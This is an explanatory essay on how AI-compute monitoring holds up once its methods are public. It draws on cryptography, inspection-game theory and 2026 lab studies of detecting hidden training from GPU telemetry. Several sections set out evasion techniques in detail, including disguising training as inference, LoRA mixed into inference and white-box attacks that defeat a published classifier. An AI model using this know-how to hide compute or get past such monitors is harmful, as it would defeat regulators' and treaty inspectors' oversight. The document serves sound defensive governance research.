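# How well AI-compute monitoring works once its methods are public

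## Signals, monitors and Kerckhoffs's principle

AI-compute monitoring means watching the hardware that trains and runs large AI models to find out how much computing someone does, where, and of what kind. The United States already controls exports of high-end AI chips. Researchers have proposed going much further, with monitoring that would let a regulator enforce limits on the largest domestic AI projects or let a state check that a rival keeps to a treaty. The monitor may be a regulator, a treaty inspector, an intelligence service or a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing). The operator is whoever owns, runs or rents the monitored chips.

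The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives the usual case for monitoring hardware. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects that a monitor can count and a government can withhold. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips.

Researchers have published most of their proposed monitoring methods, so an operator with something to hide can read them as easily as a regulator can. How well a method works after that depends on what the operator has learned and how difficult or expensive it would be to act on it.

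### Training runs and the signals they give off

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and corrects the weights slightly after each portion. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent training run at the frontier (the most capable models of the day) at about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the figure used in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). At that rate, the run would take one chip about 3,000 years and 100,000 chips about twelve days, assuming perfect efficiency, which no real cluster reaches.

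The chips also have to stay synchronized. A big model does not fit into one chip's memory, so engineers split the weights among many chips, which exchange results after every correction. This requires very fast links, and usually the chips must be close together.

Inference is the running of a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Ostrovsky estimates that one answer takes on the order of 10¹⁴ operations, so a frontier training run uses about as many operations as a trillion answers. Inference needs far less communication between chips than training does, and a company can spread it over many sites. But the same chips can do both. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimated in 2025 that AI's power demand divides about equally between training, experiments and inference. Finding a large AI site therefore doesn't show that a model is being trained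 there, or that any such training is forbidden. Shavit points out that training a model for crime takes the same hardware as training one for social benefit.

Large training runs need a lot of power because they use many chips. By 2025 the largest runs drew more than 100 megawatts, and many lasted over 100 days, according to Epoch AI. All of that electricity becomes heat in a small space. A cabinet of 72 AI chips, a little over two metres tall, uses more than 100 kilowatts, while a cabinet in an ordinary data centre commonly uses 10, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat, so operators run liquid through metal plates on the chips and release the heat outdoors through rows of chillers or cooling towers, which satellites can photograph.

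At the upper end, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch reports that such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. They also measure only capacity, and a site may draw less power than its capacity and serve many users at once.

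A signal is anything observable that gives information about computing, and monitoring proposals use five main kinds. Power draw is the electricity a chip or site consumes, from which a monitor can roughly estimate the computing done. Cooling signatures are the chillers, cooling towers and waste heat outside a dense AI site. Chip supply-chain records are the sales, shipping and customs documents that trace AI chips from factory to owner. Cloud customer data are what a provider knows about who rents its chips and how heavily they use them. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in a chip or its firmware (its built-in low-level software) that report on, verify or limit the chip's use. One example is attestation, in which a chip sends a signed statement to prove its identity or state to a remote party.

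These signals are useful for different tasks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking the work an operator has declared to the monitor and making sure that there is no undeclared compute, whether on known chips or at hidden sites. A row of chillers may reveal an undeclared site, but it reveals almost nothing about what the chips inside are computing. Attestation can support a detailed account of what a chip did, but only if the monitor knows the chip exists.

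### Method and key

In January 1883 a French military journal published the first part of *La cryptographie militaire*, an essay on ciphers by the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. The French army relied at the time on a code dictionary, which was useless once the enemy had a copy. The second of Kerckhoffs's six requirements for a military cipher is that the system must not require secrecy ("qu'il n'exige pas le secret") and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm.

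Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the material part of the system, such as its tables, dictionaries and mechanical devices, and not to the key, the short piece of information that sender and receiver share. He argued that the army should give up secret methods altogether, because a secret system in too many hands could fall to the enemy in any engagement, even if no clerk was corrupt. It should accept only a procedure that it could teach openly in its schools and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy. His third requirement was that the key be easy to remember without notes and easy to change, which implies that whatever has to stay secret should be small and replaceable.

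Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), turned this advice into the mathematical assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". He anticipated the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system, and replied that this uncertainty can be treated as part of the key, so that the enemy faces a list of possible systems, each with a probability. He also argued that the assumption is safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because "one must expect his system to be found out eventually". Under this assumption, the legitimate reader differs from the enemy only in knowing the particular key. Shannon concluded that a system with only one possible key provides no secrecy, since both sides hold the same information.

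Cryptographers still design by this rule. The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* contrasts it with "security through obscurity", the hope that an opponent will not figure out how a system works.

When Kerckhoffs's principle is applied to monitoring, the method is how a signal is read, including the thresholds. A method is public if the operator knows all of it. An informed operator is one that knows the method and changes its behaviour to evade it. The key is the small part that still stays secret, such as a signing key or the random choice of sites to inspect.

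The comparison fits Shavit's proposal closely. Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally pause the chip and hash a snapshot of the weights in its memory, giving a short fingerprint that practically no other data would produce. In one version, the chip then signs the fingerprint with a private key and sends it to a server that the monitor trusts. The operator must later produce training records that account for the fingerprint. The hash function is public by design, and the average frequency of snapshots and everything inspectors do with them could be public too. The operator must not have the private key or know in advance when the chip will take its snapshots.

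### Where the comparison strains

A power monitor records how a site's electricity use varies over time, computes some feature of the curve and compares it with a threshold. None of these steps uses a secret key, so an operator that knows the feature and the threshold can run the same calculation on its own meter readings and learn the result before the monitor does. This is equivalent to Shannon's one-key system. If the test worked only because operators did not know about it, it will stop working once it is published.

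A signal without a secret key can still be useful once the monitoring method is public. Computing that uses a hundred megawatts needs a hundred megawatts of supply and gives off the same amount of heat, even if the operator knows how the monitor works. Physical necessity can therefore protect some signals as a key protects a cipher, but how much protection it gives has to be established separately for each signal.

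Monitoring also reverses the roles, because the party that follows Kerckhoffs's advice is hiding a message when it uses a cipher but is trying to read what the operator hides when it acts as a monitor. Shannon left out what he called concealment systems, such as invisible ink, in which the existence of a message is the secret, because he considered them "primarily a psychological problem". A hidden data centre is a form of concealment, as is a forbidden training run disguised as ordinary work. Shannon's assumption about what an opponent knows therefore carries over to monitoring, but his theorems on ciphers mostly do not.

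Two generals who share a cipher keep the key with them, whereas a chip's signing key stays for months or years in the building of the operator, who has the most reason to extract it. Shavit concedes that unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, and relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards.

### Intelligence, regulation and negotiated verification

How much secrecy a monitor can keep depends on its relation to the operator, and here three settings differ.

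In unilateral intelligence, a state watches another without asking. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list five methods that need little or no access from the country under suspicion: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. A spy agency can keep secret which of them it uses and how sensitive its instruments are. Baker and colleagues treat national intelligence as one of six layers of verification but omit it from their table of open research problems, partly because their work is unclassified. But they note that intelligence findings are harder for third parties to check. A state that wants others to believe an accusation may have to reveal some of its method.

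Domestic regulation leaves much less room for secrecy. A government sets rules for companies within its borders, makes them keep records and penalises violations. Companies need to know a reporting threshold to comply with it, so the published rule includes it. Private firms may also do much of the checking. In one arrangement described by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, developers would notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and cloud providers would confirm the notification before granting access to the chips. Staff at every large provider would then know the procedure. A regulator can still keep secret which company it will audit next, and that choice is a key in Kerckhoffs's sense.

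Negotiated verification, in which states agree to check one another, leaves even less room for secret methods. The monitor's devices may have to be installed in a rival's data centres, near its most valuable secrets, and the rival will want to know that they do only what the agreement allows. Baker and colleagues therefore assume that both sides have vetted the measuring devices, and call for open-source designs for the security features of AI chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise wants several states to audit hardware and software for hidden backdoors. It also suggests an arrangement close to Kerckhoffs's principle, in which a developer and an evaluator run code that both can review, while the developer keeps the model private and the evaluator keeps the test questions private. The Board adds that this confidentiality would probably not hold against every state.

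Even a monitor that tries to keep its methods secret has to reckon with several ways out:

- Research papers. Wasil and colleagues print an example of a broad evasion technique for each method they propose, to illustrate how an adversary might try to get round it. Epoch AI publishes its procedure for finding and measuring AI data centres, which starts from news reports and satellite images.
- Laws and regulations, which have to state what firms must report and above what size.
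- Court filings. A prosecutor who charges a smuggler, or a regulator whose fine a company contests, may have to set out how the evidence came to light.
- Product documents. A chipmaker that sells a security feature must explain to customers how to use it, and the chip itself is in the customer's hands.
- Leaks and theft. Kerckhoffs recalls that during Napoleon's war in Spain a Spaniard stole the cipher of Marshal Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

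Regulators and treaty verifiers should therefore plan from the start for operators who know their monitoring methods. An intelligence service has more freedom to keep its methods secret, but Shannon's warning to expect eventual discovery applies to it too.

### Measuring how well a signal holds up

The basic measure is the detection rate, the share of real violations that a test flags. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of compliant cases that the test wrongly flags, because a test that flags everything catches every violator. Suppose a monitor screens 1,000 sites, five of which break the rules. A test with a 90 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false-alarm rate will flag four or five violators and about fifty innocent sites. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1 percent, the test will flag the same violators and about one innocent site. Two tests can be compared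 only by their detection rates at the same false-alarm rate.

A detection rate also depends on the size of the violation and the time allowed to catch it. Shavit, for instance, calculates how many chips inspectors must sample for a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, and his result holds only for runs of at least twice the permitted size. The rate also depends on which operators were tested. It can be far higher for operators that made no attempt to hide than for informed ones, and a public method should be judged by its rate against informed operators.

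The next consideration is the overhead of hiding, meaning the extra computing, money or time an operator must spend to escape a signal. Kerckhoffs asked that a cipher be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically. The same standard is enough for a monitor, so hiding can remain possible if the overhead exceeds what the violation is worth. The overhead can be expressed as a delay. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, an operator whose hiding doubles the computing it needs falls five to six months behind the frontier, while one that needs 5 percent more falls about two weeks behind.

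The remaining measure is the time until a countermeasure appears, counted from the day operators can learn the method to the day they can evade it with an overhead they are willing to accept. Some experts in Kerckhoffs's time thought a field cipher needed to hold for only three or four hours, since orders go out of date. Kerckhoffs disagreed, partly because solving one dispatch exposes every later one in the same key. A monitor has somewhat better reason to value short-lived protection, because an operator that learns the method can change only what it does from then on, and the monitor's earlier recordings remain useful as evidence.

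How long a delay needs to be depends on how fast the monitor can replace what it has lost. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated on-chip mechanisms to take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's chips. If operators could get round such a mechanism within months by changing their software, the monitor would always be behind. The monitor may have the advantage with cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI, a campus like OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene takes around two years to build, and an operator cannot easily rebuild an existing campus after reading a new paper on satellite detection.

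## What theory says about disclosing a detection method

An operator can learn a monitor's method without reading about it, by trying something and watching whether the monitor reacts. How much can be learned from each attempt is central to a model by the law professor Peter Swire. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) starts from a contradiction between two slogans, "there is no security through obscurity" from computer security experts and "loose lips sink ships" from military experts. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) asks how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalises beyond ciphers.

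Swire sorts cases by two effects. Disclosure may help attackers by pointing them to a weakness they would otherwise have missed. It may also help defenders, by teaching them how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it. Each effect can be small or large, which gives four cases:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
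| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Monitoring methods fall into different categories. The sensitivity of a spy satellite belongs with military secrets, because publishing it would help the operators being monitored and hardly anyone else. A cloud provider's customer checks are closer to information sharing, because many providers need to know what a suspicious order looks like, and telling them all would also let dishonest customers find out.

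Secrecy works best against a first attempt. Swire's early draft *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but anyone who survives the fall or sees it will walk around the pit next time and can tell others where it is. Attackers can easily try a firewall, a mass-market program or a cipher again and again, so keeping the design secret soon stops protecting them. AI chips are similar, since an operator that owns one can test its security features in private for as long as it likes.

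A burglar, however, can finish a break-in without noticing a hidden camera, and even repeated break-ins reveal little if the owner keeps the pictures private. Swire therefore treats surveillance as an exception to the case for openness. He thought that security alone probably did not justify publishing the design of Carnivore, an FBI system for intercepting e-mail, though other reasons might.

Compute monitoring is a kind of surveillance, so it seems to benefit from secret methods, but only as long as the monitor does not reveal what it finds. Swire notes that attackers can infer that a camera exists from pictures the owner later publishes. To deter violations, a monitor must act on its findings, through fines or public accusations, and each time it does, operators learn something about its methods.

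Shostack (2004), in the blog post *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that defenders cannot easily estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt, and that underestimating this leads to bad decisions. Swire agreed in a comment that this is often hard to estimate, and said surveillance had seemed the one clear area where the watcher's methods should stay secret.

### Changing features to pass a known test

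Swire ranks his variables only as high or low, whereas strategic classification, a branch of machine-learning theory, models the same conflict mathematically. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury first commits to a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects each case based on its measured features. The Contestant knows the rule and may change its features before the Jury applies it, but changing them reduces its payoff. The Jury wants to judge the original features correctly, while the Contestant wants to be accepted with the smallest possible reduction in payoff.

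*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) restates the game with simple payoffs. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a Contestant facing rejection makes the lowest-cost change that gets it accepted, as long as that change costs less than 2. Otherwise it changes nothing.

A monitor that expects operators to game its test can publish a stricter threshold. Suppose it scores some feature of a site's power curve from 0 to 100, and forbidden training gives scores above 50. Passing the test is worth $10 million to an operator, and lowering the score by one point costs $1 million. If the monitor publishes a threshold of 50, every violator with a score below 60 will lower it enough to pass. If the monitor publishes 40 instead, every violator has to lower its score by more than 10 points, which costs more than passing is worth. The test then catches violators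 even though they know the threshold. However, compliant sites with scores between 40 and 50 must now spend up to $10 million each to avoid a false alarm.

If lowering the score by one point costs only $50,000, a violator can bring even a score of 100 down to zero for $5 million, and no threshold will separate violators from everyone else. Keeping the threshold secret would at best delay this failure, because the feature would still be cheap to change.

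For a natural class of cost functions, Hardt and colleagues found efficient algorithms that come arbitrarily close to the best possible rule. The general problem is much harder. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), no efficient algorithm can find even a locally optimal rule, one that no small change improves, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe are different are in fact the same. Designers of a monitor that combines many signals should therefore expect to find a workable rule rather than the best one.

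### Keeping the test secret

Hardt and colleagues warned that "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", since a rule may leak and outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. Ghalme and colleagues quote this warning and mention a German project that gathered data from volunteers to reconstruct the company SCHUFA's secret credit-scoring algorithm.

They then work out how secrecy affects the Jury's accuracy. Contestants have to estimate the secret rule from past decisions, such as those on their friends, while the Jury still uses a rule designed for Contestants who know it. The "price of opacity" is the Jury's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the same rule is public. If this difference is positive, the Jury would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

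Keeping the rule secret can cause the Jury to make many more errors, even when Contestants estimate the rule well. Contestants who change their features stop just past where they think the line is, because going further takes more effort. If their estimate is slightly off, many of them can land between the estimated line and the real one, and the Jury rejects them. Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose outcome changes because of such a misestimate would have passed under a public rule.

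For a monitor, a rejection is a flag, so secrecy produces extra flags. Some correctly flag violators who misjudged how far they had to go to pass, while others wrongly flag compliant operators who tried to keep clear of a threshold they could not see. The price of opacity is the number of extra wrong flags minus the number of extra correct ones, as a share of all cases. The violators caught this way would have passed the public test, so they cannot outnumber that test's errors. If the public test misjudges 3 percent of sites and secrecy changes the verdict on more than 6 percent, more than half of those changes are new errors, and secrecy makes the monitor less accurate.

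In experiments on a large set of loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that the loss from secrecy could be quite large, and that applicants with few social connections were harmed most. The Jury also doesn't know how people will respond to a secret rule. If it can predict what people will estimate the rule to be, a natural generalisation of the usual theory applies.

The case against secrecy is weaker for compute monitoring than for loans. In some of the same experiments, the price of opacity was negative, meaning that secrecy reduced the error rate. The error rate also weights false alarms and missed violations equally, whereas a treaty monitor might accept several false alarms to catch one forbidden training run. Loan applicants can learn from thousands of past decisions, but only a few companies and states train frontier models, so they have few verdicts to learn from. A secret test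 may serve an intelligence service well for some time, but it is a poor choice for a regulator that screens large numbers of mostly honest cloud customers.

### When hiding pays

Whether an informed operator acts on what it knows depends on four quantities. Let G be the gain from the violation, over and above the best lawful alternative. Let C be the cost of hiding, and p the probability that the monitor catches the operator anyway. L is everything the operator then loses, including penalties and whatever part of the gain it forfeits. A hidden violation is worth G − C − pL on average, and compliance is worth zero, so hiding a violation pays when

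G > C + pL.

A hidden violation is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the cost of hiding, C, plus the expected penalty, pL, where p is the probability of detection and L is the penalty. The operator could also violate openly and face a higher probability of detection, q. Hiding is better than violating openly if C is less than (q − p)L, the expected penalty it avoids. With a good test and a large penalty, almost any violator would rather hide.

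*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) derives the same kind of condition for people who fake features when the decision-maker can audit them. In its example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses 2 if the lender detects the lie. With a 5 percent chance of detection, lying has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant lies. At 40 percent, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The scoring rule and the cost of faking are the same in both cases.

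Suppose a forbidden training run is worth $1 billion to an operator, and detection would cost the operator $3 billion in total. If hiding the run is free, the monitor needs at least a one-in-three chance of catching it to deter the operator. If hiding it costs $700 million, a one-in-ten chance is enough.

Publishing a method tends to lower p for operators able to use what they read. It can also lower C, because they know exactly what to change and by how much. But it doesn't reduce what the physical change requires. A signal therefore remains useful after publication if changing it means giving up or slowing the activity. For example, to halve the heat from a given set of chips, an operator must accept roughly half the computing or take twice as long. Signals that depend on labels, such as the name on a cloud account or the description on a customs form, become much less useful, because changing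 a label takes almost no effort and doesn't slow the chips. Most signals lie between these extremes, and only measurements on real chips and sites can show where.

Signals that are easy to fake can still be useful if somebody checks them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a lender can bring an informative but easily faked feature back into its lending rule once audits sufficiently deter lying. A customer's stated identity is likewise of little use to a monitor unless providers sometimes verify it.

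### Random inspections under a public rule

Random inspection keeps p above zero even when operators know everything except which inspections will be drawn. Similarly, Swire's trespassers could not rely on even a perfect map of last week's pits if the owner unpredictably filled some in and dug new ones between visits.

Take a monitor with 200 declared sites and enough inspectors for 10 visits a month. It publishes its rule, which is to draw 10 sites at random every month, all equally likely, regardless of earlier visits. A given site then has a 10 in 200, or 5 percent, chance of a visit in any month. It escapes for t months only if every draw misses it, so its chance of at least one visit is

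1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵗ.

If the monitor chooses sites at random, the chance that it visits a given site at least once in twelve months is about 46 percent. Knowing this probability does not help the operator avoid a visit. If the monitor instead publishes a fixed schedule that omits the site, the chance is zero, even with the same number of visits.

With ten visits a month, the formula gives a three-month training run only a 14 percent chance of being visited. An operator with violations at three sites has about an 84 percent chance of at least one visit over a year. If inspectors recognise a violation on only 80 percent of their visits to a violating site, the yearly detection probability for one site falls from 46 to 39 percent. Under the hiding condition with no cost of hiding, a 46 percent chance of detection deters an operator only if it stands to lose more than about 2.2 times its gain. At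 14 percent, it must stand to lose seven times its gain. The same calculation applies to how many computing records a monitor has to sample.

Because the draw ignores earlier visits, no operator can rule out a visit next month. A monitor that visited every site once before returning to any would reach 60 percent of them in a year instead of 46 percent, but the operator of a site visited in the first month would know it was safe from another visit for the next nineteen months.

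Game theorists have studied inspection problems since the 1960s, starting with arms control and disarmament. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector verifies that an inspectee keeps to a legal obligation it may have an interest in breaking. The ideal inspection scheme induces the inspectee to act legally. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats the problem as an extension of statistical testing and stresses leadership, in which the inspector announces its strategy and commits to it.

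A small case of the model in von Stengel (2014), *Recursive Inspection Games*, shows how much an inspector can gain by announcing its inspection probability. The inspector has one inspection to use over two months, and the operator wants to violate once. The operator gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. The inspector loses 1 from a successful violation and, say, 0.5 from one it catches, because even then the treaty has failed to prevent it. If the inspector makes no commitment, it inspects in the first month with probability one third, the operator violates in that month with probability two thirds, and the inspector's expected loss is two thirds. If the inspector instead announces the same inspection probability and binds itself to it, for instance with a roulette wheel whose odds the operator can verify, the operator complies in the first month and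 the inspector's expected loss halves to one third.

The announcement helps because it is binding. Without that commitment, an inspector that expected compliance would rather save its visit, and an operator that knew this would violate. The remaining loss comes from the second month, because the operator can count visits and violates freely once the only inspection has been used. One remedy von Stengel suggests is for the treaty to fix an overall frequency of inspections, with a public randomising device, instead of a fixed number. In the example with 200 sites, the inspections never run out.

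The same reasoning applies to guards and patrols in security games. In the set-up described in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021), the attacker can find out how often guards visit a target but not whether they will be there at a particular hour. Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) points out that in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player loses nothing by announcing the best random strategy. For example, someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability does no worse if the opponent knows it. But the result of the draw must stay secret, because if an attacker sees the defender's actual choice before acting, a random strategy does no better than the best fixed one, according to *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026). The draw is an unusually convenient key because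 it has to stay secret only until the inspectors arrive.

Such schedules have also moved beyond theory. *Pure or Unstable* (2026), a paper on security games, cites systems that plan US Coast Guard patrols, fare inspections on public transport and wildlife protection.

### Rational operators, known payoffs and credible penalties

This analysis assumes that operators calculate correctly. The assumption is pessimistic about detection, much like Shannon's about the enemy, because a careless operator is easier to catch. But it is optimistic about deterrence, because an operator that overestimates its chances of evading detection, or whose managers keep the risk from their superiors, may violate the rules even when the hiding condition implies that it should comply. One of the Coast Guard systems allows for such errors with a quantal response model, in which attackers make mistakes but are less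 likely to make those that would hurt them more.

Most operators will probably comply anyway. The textbook chapter *Inspector Leadership* notes that inspectees behave legally in the vast majority of cases, and that both they and the inspector want to avoid false alarms. The monitor in the example makes 120 visits a year, so even a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce about one wrongful accusation a year. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that, once the harm of false accusations is counted, social welfare is highest when audits are just frequent enough to deter. They also find that a firm that does not bear this harm prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a social planner prefers milder penalties and more detection.

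The monitor also needs to know roughly what a violation is worth, and for frontier AI it has very little idea. A company might value a lead over its competitors at billions of dollars, and a government might refuse to put a price on it. In von Stengel's model, the inspector's best schedule does not depend on what the violations are worth or how many the operator plans, provided the penalty grows in proportion to the gain. Real penalties are often capped, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume a cap set by statute or limited liability. The problem is worse if the operator keeps its gain after detection, as it may once it has trained a model and copied the weights. L is then only the penalty, and if the gain is large enough, no inspection rate will deter a violation. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also show that when parties differ in what they stand to lose, the best uniform audit rate deters only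 some of them.

A penalty also has to be credible. A regulator can fine a domestic company or close its data centre, but a powerful state can dispute the finding or leave the treaty. If L is close to zero for such a state, it has little reason to hide its activity. Monitoring would then reveal that activity to other governments but would not stop it unless they were ready to respond.

Operators must also believe the announced inspection rate. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, explains that the usual argument for commitment rests on reputation, so it works only if the attacker watches the defender over time before acting. A new treaty has no record to watch, and an important violation could come in its first months. The monitor can partly make up for this by letting operators verify each draw after the visits to check whether the published rate is the real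 one.

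## Laboratory tests on recognising AI training from single chips

For a long time nobody had measured how well a chip's power draw and activity reveal training when the operator tries to disguise it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that using such readings to distinguish workloads was "likely difficult" against a well-resourced state, though perhaps feasible if inspectors got temporary access to the operator's code.

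Three studies from 2026 used real chips to test whether monitoring can tell if a chip is training a model at a given moment. Each covered a single chip, or at most eight. In two of them, researchers built a detector, disguised training to get past it, and then retrained the detector on the disguises. The third compared a chip's activity with what the operator had declared.

### How training differs from inference

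In inference, data pass through the model once, in what engineers call the forward pass. A training step adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) treat this as a physical limit on how well training can be disguised, because an operator can spread the energy use over time or train less but cannot update the weights without using that energy.

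The limit is less restrictive than it appears, because the monitor has no measure of how much text the chip has processed. High power draw may mean training on a little text or inference on a lot. On one H100, Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work, and 101 of them had the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as training. A detector therefore needs to use how the readings change over time as well as their level.

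*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that the optimizer update gives the clearest pattern. The chip's current dips briefly whenever the weights change, probably because the update mostly moves data in and out of memory.

### Five rounds of disguise and detection

Rahman and Tajdari used nine kinds of telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself, from Nvidia's management software: how busy the processor and its memory are, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction. Collecting these readings once a second does not measurably slow the chip and reveals neither the model's weights nor its training data. A more detailed profiling tool in an earlier proposal made workloads take 13 to 54 times as long.

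The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other jobs such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the outputs of 400 decision trees. It classifies short stretches of readings, usually 30 seconds long.

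Across the whole collection, the classifier was right on 98.2 percent of the runs left out of its training data, with a detection rate of 98.9 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3.1 percent. The accuracy figure covers 1,396 runs, which is possible only if it includes the disguised ones, although one passage of the paper presents it as a result for undisguised work. It mostly measures how well the classifier handles kinds of disguise it had already trained on.

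A false-alarm rate of 3.1 percent is high for continuous monitoring. If it holds for each 30-second window, a chip that runs only inference would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. A monitor would have to wait for repeated flags before investigating, or raise the threshold and miss more training.

The contest ran for five rounds. In each round, the researchers designed disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it on recordings of those disguises. The table gives each round's range of detection rates, first for the previous round's classifier and then for one retrained on other disguises but not the one being tested.

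| Round | Class of disguise | Before retraining | After retraining, disguise still unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altered usage levels | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reduced memory use, imitation of other jobs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training presented as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Training spread over several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
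| 5 | Disguises built using the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

New disguises often worked at first, but once the classifier was retrained on recordings of a disguise, it flagged that disguise every time. This favours the monitor only if it obtains such recordings, and an operator with a successful disguise has no reason to supply them.

The classifier performed better on new hardware than on new ways of disguising workloads. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy on ordinary workloads was at least 99.4 percent. A regulator could therefore probably develop one classifier on its own chips and use it at many sites.

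### Leave-one-strategy-out testing

Results on familiar disguises are little evidence of how well a classifier would detect an operator that invents its own. Rahman and Tajdari therefore sorted the disguises into 20 families and used leave-one-strategy-out testing, in which they trained the classifier on ordinary workloads and 19 of the families, tested it on the remaining family, and repeated this until each family had been left out once. All the test runs were training runs, so the results are detection rates.

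The average was 95.2 percent over the 18 families designed without knowledge of the classifier's inner workings, and 92.2 percent over all 20. The hardest family, at 42.6 percent, mixed training into a stream of inference and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adapts a finished model by training a small set of added weights. A later paper by Gargiulo and Kulp cites 98.2 percent as the leave-one-strategy-out average, but in the original that is the accuracy over the whole collection.

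Even the correct average overstates how well a public method would work. It weights every family of disguises equally, as if operators picked one at random, but an operator who knows the method can try them all on its own chips and use the one that works best. The method's worst result among the 18 families was 59 percent, against a family from the first and simplest round.

A low detection rate may matter less if the monitor can watch for longer. Suppose the classifier flags 43 percent of the 30-second windows from a disguised run and 3 percent of those from an innocent one. Over an hour, the disguised run would get about 52 flags and the innocent one about four, so the monitor could easily tell them apart. But this works only if the misses are spread more or less at random across the windows. If one version of a disguise consistently gets past the classifier, watching for longer doesn't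 help.

### An operator that has the classifier

In the fifth round, Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader full access to the fourth round's classifier, which security researchers call a white-box attack. The best disguise built this way escaped that classifier 94 percent of the time. Rahman and Tajdari then retrained the classifier, leaving out one family of white-box disguises at a time. Detection averaged 87 percent for one omitted family and 43 percent for the other.

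The 6 percent figure is more relevant to a public method because it is the worst detection rate when the operator has tailored its disguise to the version the monitor is using. The range of 43 to 87 percent applies when the monitor has moved to a newer version that the operator has not studied. There were only two white-box families, so each retrained classifier had examples from just one of them.

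Rahman and Tajdari call the fifth round "a disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. The LessWrong post *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification* objects that a developer wouldn't need to steal it, because a treaty would let both sides inspect the detector. The post proposes publishing the algorithm and keeping only the measurement schedule and the sampling draws secret, which follows Kerckhoffs's distinction between a public method and a secret key.

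The objection is right for treaties. A cloud provider monitoring its own customers is better placed, because it can keep the latest version of its monitoring method private and need not tell customers how each window scored. But the secret measurement schedule that the post recommends helps less here than in site inspections, because an operator can keep a disguise running all the time. Secrecy only ensures that the operator must accept the disguise's overhead throughout the run.

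Rahman and Tajdari nevertheless released the classifier. They invited other researchers to defeat it and publish the disguises that work, so that these can be added to its training data. In Swire's terms, they are betting that disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. They also expect energy-based measures to matter more as operators learn to manipulate the others.

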